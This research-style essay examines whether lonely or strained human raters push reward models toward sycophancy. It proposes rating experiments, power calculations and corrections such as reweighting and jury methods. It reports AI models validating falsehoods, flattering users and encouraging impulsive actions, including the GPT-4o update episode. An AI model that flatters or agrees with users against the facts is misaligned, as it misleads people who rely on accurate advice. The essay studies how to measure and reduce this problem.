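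Their *Nature* paper is the published report of the warmth-training experiment described earlier. Errors rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, including increases of 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions about common falsehoods and 4.9 on trivia. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), a warm model responded to the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack by saying it was fascinating that coughing sometimes provides relief.

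The gap in error rates between the warm models and the originals was widest, at 11.9 percentage points, when the researchers added a sentence expressing sadness to each question. Anger, happiness and expressions of closeness made no significant difference, while deference towards the model reduced the gap to 5.2 points. If lonely raters do tilt models towards warmth, the resulting errors would affect sad users more than others, and many sad users are presumably lonely too.

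Other tests ruled out some simpler explanations. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but a gap of 7.0 points remained after adjusting for length. Most of them did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training hadn't made them generally less capable. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

Tone alone may not have caused the errors. The warm replies used for training included validating language as well as empathy and informal wording, so the models may have learned to validate users directly from those replies.

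Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible origins for the link between warmth and inaccuracy. People often soften the truth to be kind, and models may learn this from human writing. Raters may also reward warmth over correctness. The experiment shows that a developer can produce the effect without new comparisons from raters. But the models had already gone through their developers' training, so the link could partly come from earlier raters.

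### User clicks and the GPT-4o update

The best-known case of a sycophantic model involved feedback from ordinary users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

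The checks before release failed partly because they relied on similar feedback. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. A trial that measures whether users like a model will not reveal that it has learned to please them too much. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check specifically for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

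ChatGPT's users can't have become much lonelier in the weeks before the update, so rising loneliness doesn't explain the sudden change in the model. Loneliness could still have contributed if the people who click the feedback buttons are lonelier than paid raters, because giving their clicks more weight would then increase lonely people's influence on the reward. OpenAI's account doesn't describe who clicked. People's general liking for agreeable answers would be enough to produce the same result.

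### Agreement that depends on the conversation

Some agreement appears only when a model is in use. Many assistants now store information about their users, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how such information affects 14 models. They used 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement with a doubtful claim, all from invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before each message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

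A profile of a different person had little effect. The increase shrank to 2.4 points when a long conversation about science and mathematics came between the correct profile and the message. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the invented users had unusually clear preferences and the researchers had tailored the messages to them.

The models had the same training with and without the profile, so the raters cannot explain the difference between the two conditions. An assistant that remembers a user's troubles might become more validating towards that user, no matter who rated its answers during training. The study did not test profiles of lonely people specifically.

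*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) offers a similar but broader explanation, treating deference to the user as a case of language models revising their answers in response to new information. Such revision is appropriate when the information is good. On this account, a sycophantic model gives too much weight to an unsupported assertion. When a prompt also contains a contradictory claim from an apparently reliable source, models agree with the source more often than with the user. A model that had simply learned to please its user should agree with the user more often.

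This explanation works better for factual questions than for personal ones. It explains why a model accepts a wrong date, but less obviously why one praises a user for missing a friend's birthday dinner. Raters could still have an influence, since their choices could teach a model to give users' words more weight. If the explanation is right, efforts to reduce sycophancy could also make models less responsive to useful information in the conversation.

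## How the bias could be tested for

Public preference datasets record what raters chose but not how lonely they were, so testing the loneliness hypothesis means collecting new comparisons. Without needing a developer's data, researchers could measure loneliness in a group of raters, have them all judge pairs from the same set of answers, and train one reward model on the lonely raters' choices and another on the other raters' choices. The study would show whether lonely raters choose differently and whether a reward model learns the difference, but only a survey of commercial raters could show how lonely those raters are.

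### Measuring loneliness and isolation

The obvious questionnaire to use is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which 64 per cent of the studies catalogued in *How (Not) to Measure Loneliness* used. The full version has 20 questions, and two common eight-question versions don't use the same eight. A three-question version asks how often people feel left out, feel isolated from others and lack companionship.

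*Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Stress Scale (PSS-10) in Ecuadorian adults* cites research in which scores on the three questions correlate at 0.82 with scores on the full scale. If the full scale measured loneliness perfectly, the short one would shrink any effect of loneliness to 82 per cent of its true size, and the study would need about 50 per cent more raters to detect it. Asking the 17 extra questions would cost less than recruiting those raters.

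Sorting people into "lonely" and "not lonely" can lose much more information. In *Single-item versus scale*, Chamberlain, Griffith and colleagues (2026) compared the three questions with a direct question about feeling lonely in the past week, using answers from 43,235 middle-aged and older Canadians. Each measure classed 23 or 24 per cent of people as lonely, but the two gave different results for 19 per cent. If the direct question were right, only 59 per cent of those the three questions class as lonely would be lonely, along with 13 per cent of the rest, and a true 5-point difference in choices between lonely and other raters would be measured as 2.3 points. The analysis should therefore use the full range of scores instead of a cut-off.

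A study should measure isolation separately from loneliness, for example with the six-question Lubben scale described in *Social factors and the prevalence of social isolation*. The scale asks how often people see relatives and friends, and how many they could ask for help or talk to about private matters. Scores run from 0 to 30, and a score below 12 indicates isolation. *The association between feelings of loneliness and the number of social relationships* reports a correlation between the two of only -0.13 among healthy German adults and -0.23 among those with depression. A study that measured both could therefore separate the effect of feeling lonely from the effect of having little regular social contact.

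Raters should fill in these questionnaires on a different day from the comparisons. They could guess the study's purpose from questions about companionship. Such questions may also change their judgments, since Bartz and colleagues found that reminding people of a close relationship made them anthropomorphise less.

### Writing the answer pairs

The two answers in a pair should differ only in validation. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a method called RATE for this kind of problem. A language model rewrites an answer to add the feature under study, then rewrites the result to remove it. The researchers compare the two rewrites with each other rather than comparing either with the original, so that any accidental effect of machine rewriting appears in both.

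To find out whether lonely raters' liking for validation peaks at a higher level than other raters', a test needs more than two versions of each answer. It could start from the five levels devised by Yu and Rau: an answer can question the user's view, take no side, support the user within limits, side with the user and offer praise, or glorify the user. Participants noticed an especially large increase in sycophancy between limited support and outright siding, so comparing answers from those two levels would be especially useful. Extra pairs about conflicts in personal relationships would also help, because in some of these conflicts trust fell less steeply as validation became excessive, and the most flattering answers regained some perceived warmth.

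In Yu and Rau's study, the answers that validate the user more are also more effusive. A new study should vary tone and validation separately, so that raters sometimes have to choose between a warm correction and a cool endorsement. Raters who crave connection should tend to prefer the correction, while raters who fear rejection should tend to prefer the endorsement. A separate panel could check the finished answers with Yu and Rau's six-question sycophancy scale, which includes a question about whether the assistant would have agreed even if the user had clearly been in the wrong.

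A computer would assign pairs of answers to raters at random and randomise which answer appears on the left. Half the raters could choose the more helpful answer, and the other half the answer they would rather receive. If lonely raters differed from others only when judging helpfulness, they might just be interpreting "helpful" differently. To check this, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understood the criteria.

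### The regression

Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if rater $i$ picks the more validating answer in pair $j$, and 0 otherwise. A suitable model is

$$\ln \frac{P(Y_{ij}=1)}{P(Y_{ij}=0)} = a + m L_i + s S_i + c \cdot Z_i + u_i + v_j + w_j L_i$$

The log-odds of picking the validating answer depend on a general preference $a$ and on the rater's loneliness $L_i$, isolation $S_i$ and other recorded traits $Z_i$. The term $u_i$ is any leaning of the rater that these traits don't explain, and $v_j$ is the appeal of the particular pair. The last term lets the effect of loneliness vary between pairs. Ali and colleagues fitted a similar model to their ratings, with terms for each participant and each prompt but not for loneliness.

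The second link depends on the moderator effect, $m$. The coefficients are in the same units as rewards because the Bradley-Terry model uses the same log-odds.

### How many raters the study needs

The number of raters depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For illustration, suppose that lonely raters pick the validating answer 60 per cent of the time and others 55 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs

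$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.55 \times 0.45\,]}{(0.60 - 0.55)^2} \approx 1{,}530$$

independent comparisons. But one person's choices tend to resemble one another. If each rater makes 50 comparisons and any two of them correlate at 0.05, the design effect is $1 + 49 \times 0.05 = 3.45$. Each group then needs about 5,300 comparisons, from some 106 raters.

| Comparisons per rater | Raters per group, correlation 0.05 | Raters per group, correlation 0.10 |
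|---|---|---|
| 10 | 222 | 291 |
| 50 | 106 | 181 |
| 200 | 84 | 160 |

Having each rater make 200 comparisons instead of 50 reduces the number of raters needed by only about 20 per group. Recruiting more people is a better use of money, particularly if long sessions change how people rate. If a quarter of the available raters are lonely, the researchers would have to screen about 420 people to find 106 lonely ones.

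The calculation leaves out variation between the answer pairs. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, warn that most power formulas don't cover studies that sample both people and materials. Suppose the effect of loneliness averages 5 points but varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 10 points. With only 50 different pairs, the chance of detecting the average effect falls from 80 to about 59 per cent. With 400 pairs, it is about 77 per cent. The study therefore needs several hundred pairs, though each rater needs to see only 50 of them.

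Inconsistent choices will also make any difference look smaller. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same answer only 68 per cent of the time. That figure would arise if everyone had a settled preference but recorded the wrong one a fifth of the time. At that error rate, a 5-point difference in recorded choices would reflect one of about 8 points in settled preferences.

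With 106 raters per group, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, so if this study found no difference between the groups, a true difference larger than that would be unlikely. In that case, raising the lonely share of a rater pool from 17 to 25 per cent would shift the pool's choices by less than 0.3 points on average, although the effect could still be larger on a few kinds of prompt.

### Age, income, depression and AI use

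Researchers can randomise which answers raters see but not which raters are lonely, so lonely raters may differ from others in ways that also affect their ratings. In the survey by Chamberlain and colleagues, 11 per cent of the people who were lonely on both measures had incomes below $20,000, compared with 3 per cent of those who were lonely on neither. The lonely group was also about a year older on average. Raters on low incomes might favour validating answers because of stress about money, for example, and researchers who simply compared lonely raters with others would attribute this to loneliness. Including age and income in the regression addresses the problem if the researchers measure them well.

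Depression is harder to adjust for because it overlaps with loneliness. *The Association of Social Support and Loneliness with Symptoms of Depression*, a meta-analysis of research during the COVID-19 pandemic, found an average correlation of 0.49 between loneliness and depressive symptoms. Adjusting for depression would therefore leave about three quarters of the variation in loneliness, and the study would need roughly a third more raters. The choice of depression questionnaire also matters, because the direct loneliness question that Chamberlain and colleagues used belongs to a ten-question depression scale, and adjusting for that scale's total would partly adjust for loneliness itself.

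Adjustment could also remove a real effect. If loneliness makes people depressed and depression makes them want reassurance, loneliness still biases the ratings, but its coefficient would be near zero after adjusting for depression. A developer who wants to know whether a lonelier pool produces a more validating model needs the unadjusted difference. The adjusted difference is more useful for judging whether loneliness itself is responsible, so researchers should report both.

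AI use presents the same difficulty. It was one of the traits that predicted participants' ratings in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Heavy users may be used to validating answers, or tired of them, but people may also use chatbots heavily because they are lonely. Randomly restricting AI use would not resolve this, because it changed loneliness only slightly in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

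### Training a reward model on each group

Researchers could test the third link by training one reward model on lonely raters' choices and another on the same number of choices from everyone else. Ali and colleagues used a similar method and found differences between groups with only 5,475 ratings of each quality across all participants, so the example's 5,300 comparisons per group should be enough for a first attempt.

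Both models must be trained with the same method for handling disagreement between raters. When Ali and colleagues trained models on every rating, toxicity fell by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 when they trained on majority votes. That difference is larger than any they found between groups of raters.

Two models trained from scratch on limited data might differ in many ways by chance. *PAFO* (2026) describes an alternative in which developers first train a reward model on all raters' choices and then continue training it on a minority's. For a fair comparison, a copy of the model from the first stage should receive the same amount of further training on the other raters' choices.

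The researchers would then score new answer pairs that differ only in validation. The average difference in reward is a better measure than the share of pairs in which the validating answer scores higher. To see how large a difference between the models chance produces, the researchers could divide the raters at random 19 times and retrain the models after each division. If loneliness has no effect, there is a one in 20 chance that the real division produces the largest extra reward for validation in the model trained on lonely raters. Training a language model against each reward model would extend the test to the fourth link.

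### Strain as a passing cause

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a related bias that doesn't require unusual raters. They suggest that sustained strain during rating work shifts people towards answers that comfort the user immediately and validate them unconditionally. A rater might arrive already strained from labelling violent material, or become strained while comparing answers to users who write about abuse or suicide. One reason to expect this shift comes from attachment theory, in which distress makes people seek closeness and safety.

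They name three stages. A *rater state shift* is the change in a person's preferences under strain. The *rater state confound* is the resulting distortion in the recorded choices, and *rater state bias* is the part of that distortion that remains in the reward signal after training combines everyone's choices. They call the expected style of answer "survival level emotional authenticity". It combines immediate acknowledgement of feelings, unconditional validation, mirroring of the user's emotions, and a long stretch of comfort before any advice.

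The paper presents a hypothesis and no direct evidence for it, and nobody has shown that strain changed the comparisons behind any model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions, which outsiders can test to different degrees:

| Prediction | Can outsiders test it? |
|---|---|
| Raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with their exposure to distressing content | No, this needs developers' records of individual raters |
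| The comforting style is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral ones | Yes, by comparing a model's answers across topics |
| Models from different rater populations and working conditions differ most on emotional prompts | Only if they know those conditions |
| On prompts about distress, affected models validate more relative to how often they redirect the user | They can measure the ratio, but not identify the affected models |
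| On borderline safety prompts, affected models offer support more often and give fewer formulaic refusals | They can count refusals, but not identify the affected models |

The proposed audit of public models uses 200 prompts, 50 in each of four categories: trauma, loneliness or lost relationships, neutral information, and borderline safety cases. Each model answers every prompt at least five times. Software then measures features such as how early the first validating sentence appears, how much therapeutic language the answer contains, and the ratio of validating sentences to sentences that redirect the user.

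A pilot would apply these measures to several versions of one small Llama model that differ in their preference training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would count the pilot as a success if the gap between distressed and neutral prompts differed between versions by more than 0.3 standard deviations. Success would only validate the measuring instrument, as they acknowledge, because the versions also differ in their data and training methods.

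The prediction that outsiders can test most easily is that strain makes answers warmer on some topics than on others, but this is also the least distinctive prediction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk contrast this pattern with a general push towards warmth that affects all topics about equally. But ordinary raters would presumably also want more comfort in an answer to a grieving widow than in one about converting cups to grams. Chronically lonely raters would produce the same pattern if their taste for validation appeared mainly on personal prompts. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a model's answers alone whether the pattern comes from strain, loneliness or ordinary courtesy.

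### Telling a trait from a state

Tracking each rater's choices over time could distinguish the effects of chronic loneliness from those of strain. If chronic loneliness contributes to the bias, lonely raters should choose differently from other raters from their first comparison, and the difference should persist from week to week. If strain contributes, the same rater should become more likely to choose validating answers during a hard session or after a run of distressing prompts, and should recover after a rest.

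Loneliness varies within a person over time as well as between people. In *Temporal interaction of suicidal ideations and behaviors with loneliness*, a study of patients with persistent depression, about 70 to 80 per cent of the variation in most momentary loneliness scores was within individuals rather than between them. The share may be lower among ordinary raters, and some of it is measurement error. In *Within-Person Fluctuations in Momentary Loneliness Among People With Schizophrenia*, people with higher scores on the UCLA Loneliness Scale felt lonelier on average, but the scores did not explain how their loneliness rose and fell.

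Researchers would therefore need both kinds of measure. Alongside the questionnaire, they could ask raters several times per session how far they agree with "At the moment I feel lonely", an item from *Sustained High‐Loneliness States in Persistent Depressive Disorder* with answers from 0 to 100. The regression can then replace $mL_i$ with two terms:

$$m_{\text{trait}}\,\bar{L}_i + m_{\text{state}}\,(L_{it} - \bar{L}_i)$$

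$L_{it}$ is rater $i$'s loneliness at time $t$, and $\bar{L}_i$ is that rater's average. The first coefficient compares lonelier people with less lonely ones, and the second compares each person's lonelier moments with their less lonely ones. Strain scores could be added to the model in the same way.

Hidden repeats provide a more direct test of drift. If a rater judges the same pair early and late in a session, age, income and chronic loneliness stay the same, so none of them can explain a change on its own. If choices changed on 32 per cent of repeats, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, detecting a 5-point rise in validating choices would take about 1,000 repeated pairs. The 212 raters in the trait study could supply these with five repeats each in 50 comparisons, twice the 5 per cent that Ghafouri and colleagues suggest as an inexpensive check. But 50 comparisons may be too few to strain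 anybody, so a proper test of the rater-state hypothesis would probably have to last for weeks.

Fatigue can also change ratings over time. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled text in successive batches, and the average length of a run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9. Their agreement fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became more common. If the validating answer appears on the left half the time, a tired rater who keeps clicking the same side will choose it about half the time. This kind of fatigue would therefore weaken a preference for validation, whereas the proposed effect of strain would strengthen it.

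Some drift happens between sessions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether a certain figure of speech in research papers was annoying. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for recent papers rose from 5.6 per cent in one batch to 10.0 per cent in another labelled on a different day, but stayed flat within each batch. A test that looked only for change within a session would have missed this rise. Because the items came in random order, the drift affected all types of item alike and was less likely to distort comparisons between them.

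Researchers would get the clearest evidence about strain by randomly assigning some raters to read distressing messages before they judge the test pairs. They could not randomly assign chronic loneliness, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that an experiment with distressing messages would need ethical review because it could retraumatise participants.

Developers could check their existing records for drift in raters' choices, using timestamps, rater identifiers and the share of distressing prompts each person had recently seen. They would have to allow for changes in the instructions and in the models that wrote the answers. They would also need the identifiers to distinguish changes in individual raters from changes in who is in the pool. If sociable raters leave for other jobs and lonelier ones stay, the pool's choices could become more validating over time without any individual rater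 drifting.

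## Reweighting, screening and other remedies

If tests showed that lonely raters had tilted a reward model, the developer could keep the same comparisons and change how much each one counts. Pollsters do this when a survey reaches too many retired people. Reweighting is cheaper than hiring new raters, but it corrects only for the mix of raters, so it would not remove a preference for validation that raters of every kind share.

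### Weighting raters to match a population

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, adapt the pollsters' method to people who label training data. Applied to loneliness, it has four steps:

1. Choose a target population and find out what share of it is lonely.
2. Ask the raters the same questions, and work out what share of the comparisons lonely raters made.
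3. Divide each group's share of the target population by its share of the comparisons to get its weight.
4. Use the weights when training the reward model.

If group $g$ makes up a share $P_g$ of the target population and $S_g$ of the comparisons, its weight is

$$w_g = \frac{P_g}{S_g}$$

In the earlier worked example, lonely raters made 40 per cent of the comparisons and picked the validating answer 65 per cent of the time, against 55 per cent for other raters. If 20 per cent of the target population is lonely, lonely raters get a weight of 0.20/0.40 = 0.5 and other raters get 0.80/0.60 = 1.33. The pool's weighted rate is then

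$$0.4 \times 0.5 \times 65\% + 0.6 \times 1.33 \times 55\% = 57\%$$

instead of 59 per cent. The weights enter the training loss, the measure of prediction error that training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\sum_i w_i \ln \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^+) - r(x_i, y_i^-)\big)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $y_i^+$ is the answer the rater picked in comparison $i$, $y_i^-$ is the other answer, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $w_i$ is the weight of the rater's group. A wrong prediction about a lonely rater's choice now adds half as much to the loss as before.

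Unequal weights make the result noisier. The usual formula for the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which in this example comes to about 86 per cent of the original. The developer gives up the equivalent of 14 per cent of the data, so 10,000 weighted comparisons are about as precise as 8,600 unweighted ones.

With $\beta$ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a validating answer by 17 with the correction and by 38 without it. The factor would be 1 if the pool had no preference for validation, but weighting can't achieve that because both groups pick the validating answer more than half the time. Even giving every lonely rater a weight of zero would leave the rate at 55 per cent and the factor at 7.4.

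The correction would probably be smaller in practice. If 25 per cent of the raters and 17 per cent of the population are lonely, the weights are 0.68 for lonely raters and 1.11 for the others. Reweighting then lowers the rate from 57.5 to 56.7 per cent and reduces the effective sample size by about 3 per cent.

### Tests of reweighting

Eckman and colleagues tested a simple version in which they duplicated judgments instead of changing the loss. They used 3,000 tweets and simulated two equally common types of people, one more likely than the other to call a tweet offensive. They then cut the more sensitive type to a third of the pool and trained a model on the pool's judgments. The model's estimates of the share of people who would find a tweet offensive were wrong, and the errors grew as the difference between the two types increased. Duplicating the sensitive type's judgments reduced the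 errors to about the level of a balanced pool.

The duplication barely changed the accuracy of the model's yes-or-no verdicts. For preference training, the shares matter more, because optimisation usually depends on the size of the reward gap as well as its direction. For hate speech, which was rarer, the method clearly helped only on tweets that divided people. Eckman and colleagues built the simulation so that a person's type was the only source of disagreement. With real raters, weighting reduces bias only if the trait used to set the weights is related to the judgments.

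Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tried reweighting on real ratings in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They took 1,394 participants from PRISM and matched them to American adults on seven traits, including age, education, religion and marital status. Each participant's weight was their chance of being drawn for a panel of 145 people, in a lottery like those that fill citizens' assemblies. An AI judge then ranked the trained models' answers against 75 principles written by about 1,000 Americans. The weighted version of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model beat the unweighted one 52.0 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 1.4 points.

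Another version, trained only on the comparisons of one panel of 145, beat the unweighted one 61.8 per cent of the time. Better representation alone is unlikely to explain this lead, because Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted loss equals the average loss over all the panels the lottery could draw. The one panel they drew may have been a lucky draw. Repetition may also have helped, since every version trained for the same number of steps and the panel's 5,737 comparisons therefore came up about 20 times each instead of twice. But the panel version still ranked first after shorter training, so repetition isn't the whole explanation.

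Their weighting also counts every rater equally, however many comparisons each one made. A developer could copy this part using only rater identifiers, without a questionnaire. If 25 per cent of the raters in the worked example were lonely but had made 40 per cent of the comparisons, counting raters equally would lower the pool's rate from 59 to 57.5 per cent.

### Missing scores and small groups

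Reweighting raters by loneliness requires a loneliness score for each rater, which preference datasets lack. Demographics are a poor substitute. They explained almost none of the excess depression that Ophir and colleagues found among Mechanical Turk workers, and there is no obvious reason they would do much better for loneliness.

A short questionnaire would help only a little, because it mislabels many people. At the error rates implied by Chamberlain and colleagues' Canadian comparison, weighting would reduce the influence of truly lonely raters in the worked example from 40 per cent to 35, rather than to 20, because many of them would be classed as not lonely and given more weight. The pool's rate would fall only from 59 to 58.5 per cent. A longer questionnaire would do better if raters answered honestly. But Eckman and colleagues cite evidence that some annotators misreport their characteristics,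 and workers who fear losing work over a high loneliness score have a good reason to do so.

Matching on several traits at once can also leave too few raters in each group. Dividing raters by loneliness, sex, six age bands and four levels of education produces 96 groups, so a pool of 400 would average about four raters per group. *balance* (2023), a paper about survey-weighting software, says this limits how many traits simple weighting can handle. The problem is worst for rare groups when a developer samples raters at random, as *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) points out.

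Statisticians deal with small groups by using multilevel models, which pull each group's estimate towards the overall average. This is called partial pooling. In a simple case, the estimate for group $g$ is

$$\hat{\theta}_g = \lambda_g\, \bar{y}_g + (1 - \lambda_g)\, \bar{y}, \qquad \lambda_g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2 / n_g}$$

where $\bar{y}_g$ is the group's observed rate, $\bar{y}$ is the overall rate, $n_g$ is the number of raters in the group, $\tau$ is how much true group averages vary, and $\sigma$ is how much raters vary within a group. Suppose that $\tau$ is 5 points, $\sigma$ is 15 points and the overall rate is 57 per cent. If four lonely men in their sixties pick the validating answer 75 per cent of the time, the model estimates their group's rate at about 63 per cent. With 100 such men, the estimate would be about 74 per cent. The developer then averages the groups'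 estimates using their shares of the population.

For a reward model, the equivalent is a shared reward plus an adjustment for each group, with a penalty that keeps the adjustment small for groups with little data. *PEBS* (2026) applies partial pooling to individual raters to correct for differences in how they use a 0–100 scale. In a preregistered comparison on small samples, *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026) found that partial pooling was a better estimator than AI-simulated respondents. A developer with few lonely raters should therefore be wary of using a language model to simulate more.

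### Screening raters for loneliness

A developer could also hire fewer lonely people. Companies already test raters before hiring them, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, so a loneliness questionnaire might look like one more test.

Screening applicants with a loneliness questionnaire would be inefficient. Suppose that a quarter of applicants are lonely and the questionnaire is as error-prone as the one in the Canadian comparison. The developer would turn away 24 per cent of applicants, and about two in five of those would not be lonely. The remaining pool would still be 14 per cent lonely. If raters had the same tastes as in the worked example, this pool would pick the validating answer about 1 percentage point less often than an unscreened one.

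The test would also intrude on applicants' privacy about their health, because loneliness, though not a diagnosis, overlaps heavily with depression. If both followed bell curves and correlated at 0.5, rejecting the loneliest sixth of applicants would exclude about 46 per cent of the most depressed tenth and 13 per cent of everyone else. This would put people with depression at a disadvantage for a job that many of them can do well, and it could be unlawful, depending on the country and the circumstances.

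A developer could learn how lonely its rater pool is without letting managers see anyone's score if an outside body collected the questionnaires after hiring and supplied only the weights. This would address much of the privacy objection to reweighting, though Eckman and colleagues caution that collecting such data may still require ethical review. The objection still applies to screening, which uses each person's score to decide whether to hire them.

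Screening out lonely raters excludes a group of people who will use the assistant. How serious this is depends on why a developer consults raters, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three reasons. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment to more cases than the designers have time to judge themselves. They may provide evidence about facts or about what the public thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide how the system behaves, much as a small representative assembly would.

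Loneliness is a poor reason for rejecting a rater under any of four views of what raters do. If they extend the designers' judgment, it is more sensible to test whether they judge as the designers would. If they give evidence about facts, loneliness matters only if it makes them worse at recognising good advice, which a developer can also test directly. If they give evidence about public preferences, excluding lonely people makes that evidence less accurate because it leaves out a sixth of the public. If they serve as representatives, they can hardly claim authority when the developer has removed a group because of its expected vote.

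Testing judgments directly also catches raters whom a loneliness questionnaire would miss. The test could include pairs in which the more comforting answer contains clearly bad advice. Raters who kept choosing the comforting answers would fail, whether or not they were lonely. The designers might decide which advice is bad according to their own tastes, so the test should use only cases that most people would find obvious.

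Because traits are weakly linked to inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that simple trait-based screening won't remove careless or unstable raters either. They recommend filtering out or downweighting answers that fail a consistency check, rather than excluding a type of person.

### Which population the ratings should match

The worked example assumed that 20 per cent of the target population was lonely. A developer might aim to represent all adults, the assistant's actual users, or the judgments people make after they have had time to think, and this choice can change the direction of the correction.

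Matching raters to the adult population suits an assistant that a government or school offers to everyone. It also gives some weight to people who never use the assistant but are affected by its advice. For example, if someone asks whether he was wrong to cancel on a friend's birthday dinner, the friend also has a stake in the answer.

Weighting raters to match actual users gives more influence to the people who receive the answers, but it might mean counting lonely raters more. Suppose that 30 per cent of the people who send personal prompts are lonely, against 25 per cent of the raters. Lonely raters would get a weight of 1.2 and the others 0.93, and the pool's rate would rise from 57.5 to 58 per cent. A target based on users also changes as the product changes. If comforting answers attract lonely users, each update would match the raters to a lonelier population than the last.

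Correct population shares also can't make up for poor data about each group. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, used language models to generate opinions for demographic groups and combined them to predict how whole populations answer surveys. Weighting every group equally worked better overall than weighting by population, partly because the groups with the largest population weights had the largest errors. Real raters may behave differently, but a developer should check how well it has measured each group before giving any group most of the weight.

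The third target is what people would endorse on reflection. This can differ sharply from what they pick in the moment, as experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, where people's stated wishes contrasted with their actual choices. If nearly everyone's immediate choice leans towards validation, no weighting of those choices will recover what people would endorse on reflection.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* recommends splitting ratings into separate dimensions and choosing suitable raters for each. For an answer about a broken friendship, counsellors might judge whether the advice is sound, while a representative sample of users judges the tone. A lonely rater's preference for a gentle tone would then affect the tone rating but not the judgement of whether the user should apologise.

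### Alternatives to a single average

Reweighting still produces one average. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that lets a developer decide, after collecting the data, whose judgments count. The method trains a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would score the toxicity of a new comment. The developer specifies a jury, such as six men and six women, and the system repeatedly draws matching raters, predicts their scores and reports a typical verdict.

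The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. These juries contained 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the dataset's own mix would have produced, and changed 14 per cent of the verdicts. The system also predicted individual jurors' scores better than a standard model did, with an average error of 0.62 points compared with 1.05. The changed verdicts reflect the moderators' choice of jurors, so the 14 per cent doesn't measure an improvement in accuracy.

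A jury for chatbot answers might have two lonely members out of twelve, to match the WHO's estimate of how common loneliness is. The method can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, which would help check how much loneliness matters. In the main worked example, no mix of lonely and other jurors would reliably reverse the verdict, because both groups favour the validating answer. Lonely raters picked the especially effusive answer 60 per cent of the time and others 47 per cent, so the expected majority switches to that answer when the jury includes a third lonely member. To use the method, the developer still has to know which raters are lonely.

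Mixture reward models avoid that requirement by inferring groups from the choices themselves. ElFadeel (2024) gives the general form:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(k \mid x)\; P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x, k)$$

Each $k$ is a hidden type of rater with its own rewards, and $P(k \mid x)$ is how common that type is for prompt $x$. ElFadeel cites a proof that when such types exist, a single Bradley-Terry model makes errors that more data cannot remove. But the types have no labels, so a model might separate raters who like long answers from those who like short ones without producing any division related to loneliness.

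If the developer does know the groups, it can train a reward model for each. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) combines the rewards by protecting whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_u(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r_u$ is the reward model of group $u$, $\pi$ is the language model in training, and the last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. A small example with invented rewards shows the effect:

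| Answer | Lonely raters' reward | Other raters' reward | Average, 20% lonely | Worse-off group's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusive | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| Kind | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 |
| Brisk | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.1 |

The average favours the brisk answer, which lonely users would dislike, while the worst-off rule favours the kind one. The worst-off rule also does not depend on group size, so having too many lonely raters would not change the result as long as each group supplied enough data to train its model.

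However, the rule requires the developer to set a common zero point for the groups' rewards, which comparisons alone don't provide. Adding ten to all of one group's rewards leaves its predicted choices unchanged but can change which group appears worst off. *MPO* (2025) adds that training several reward models is expensive and that competing objectives can make training unstable.

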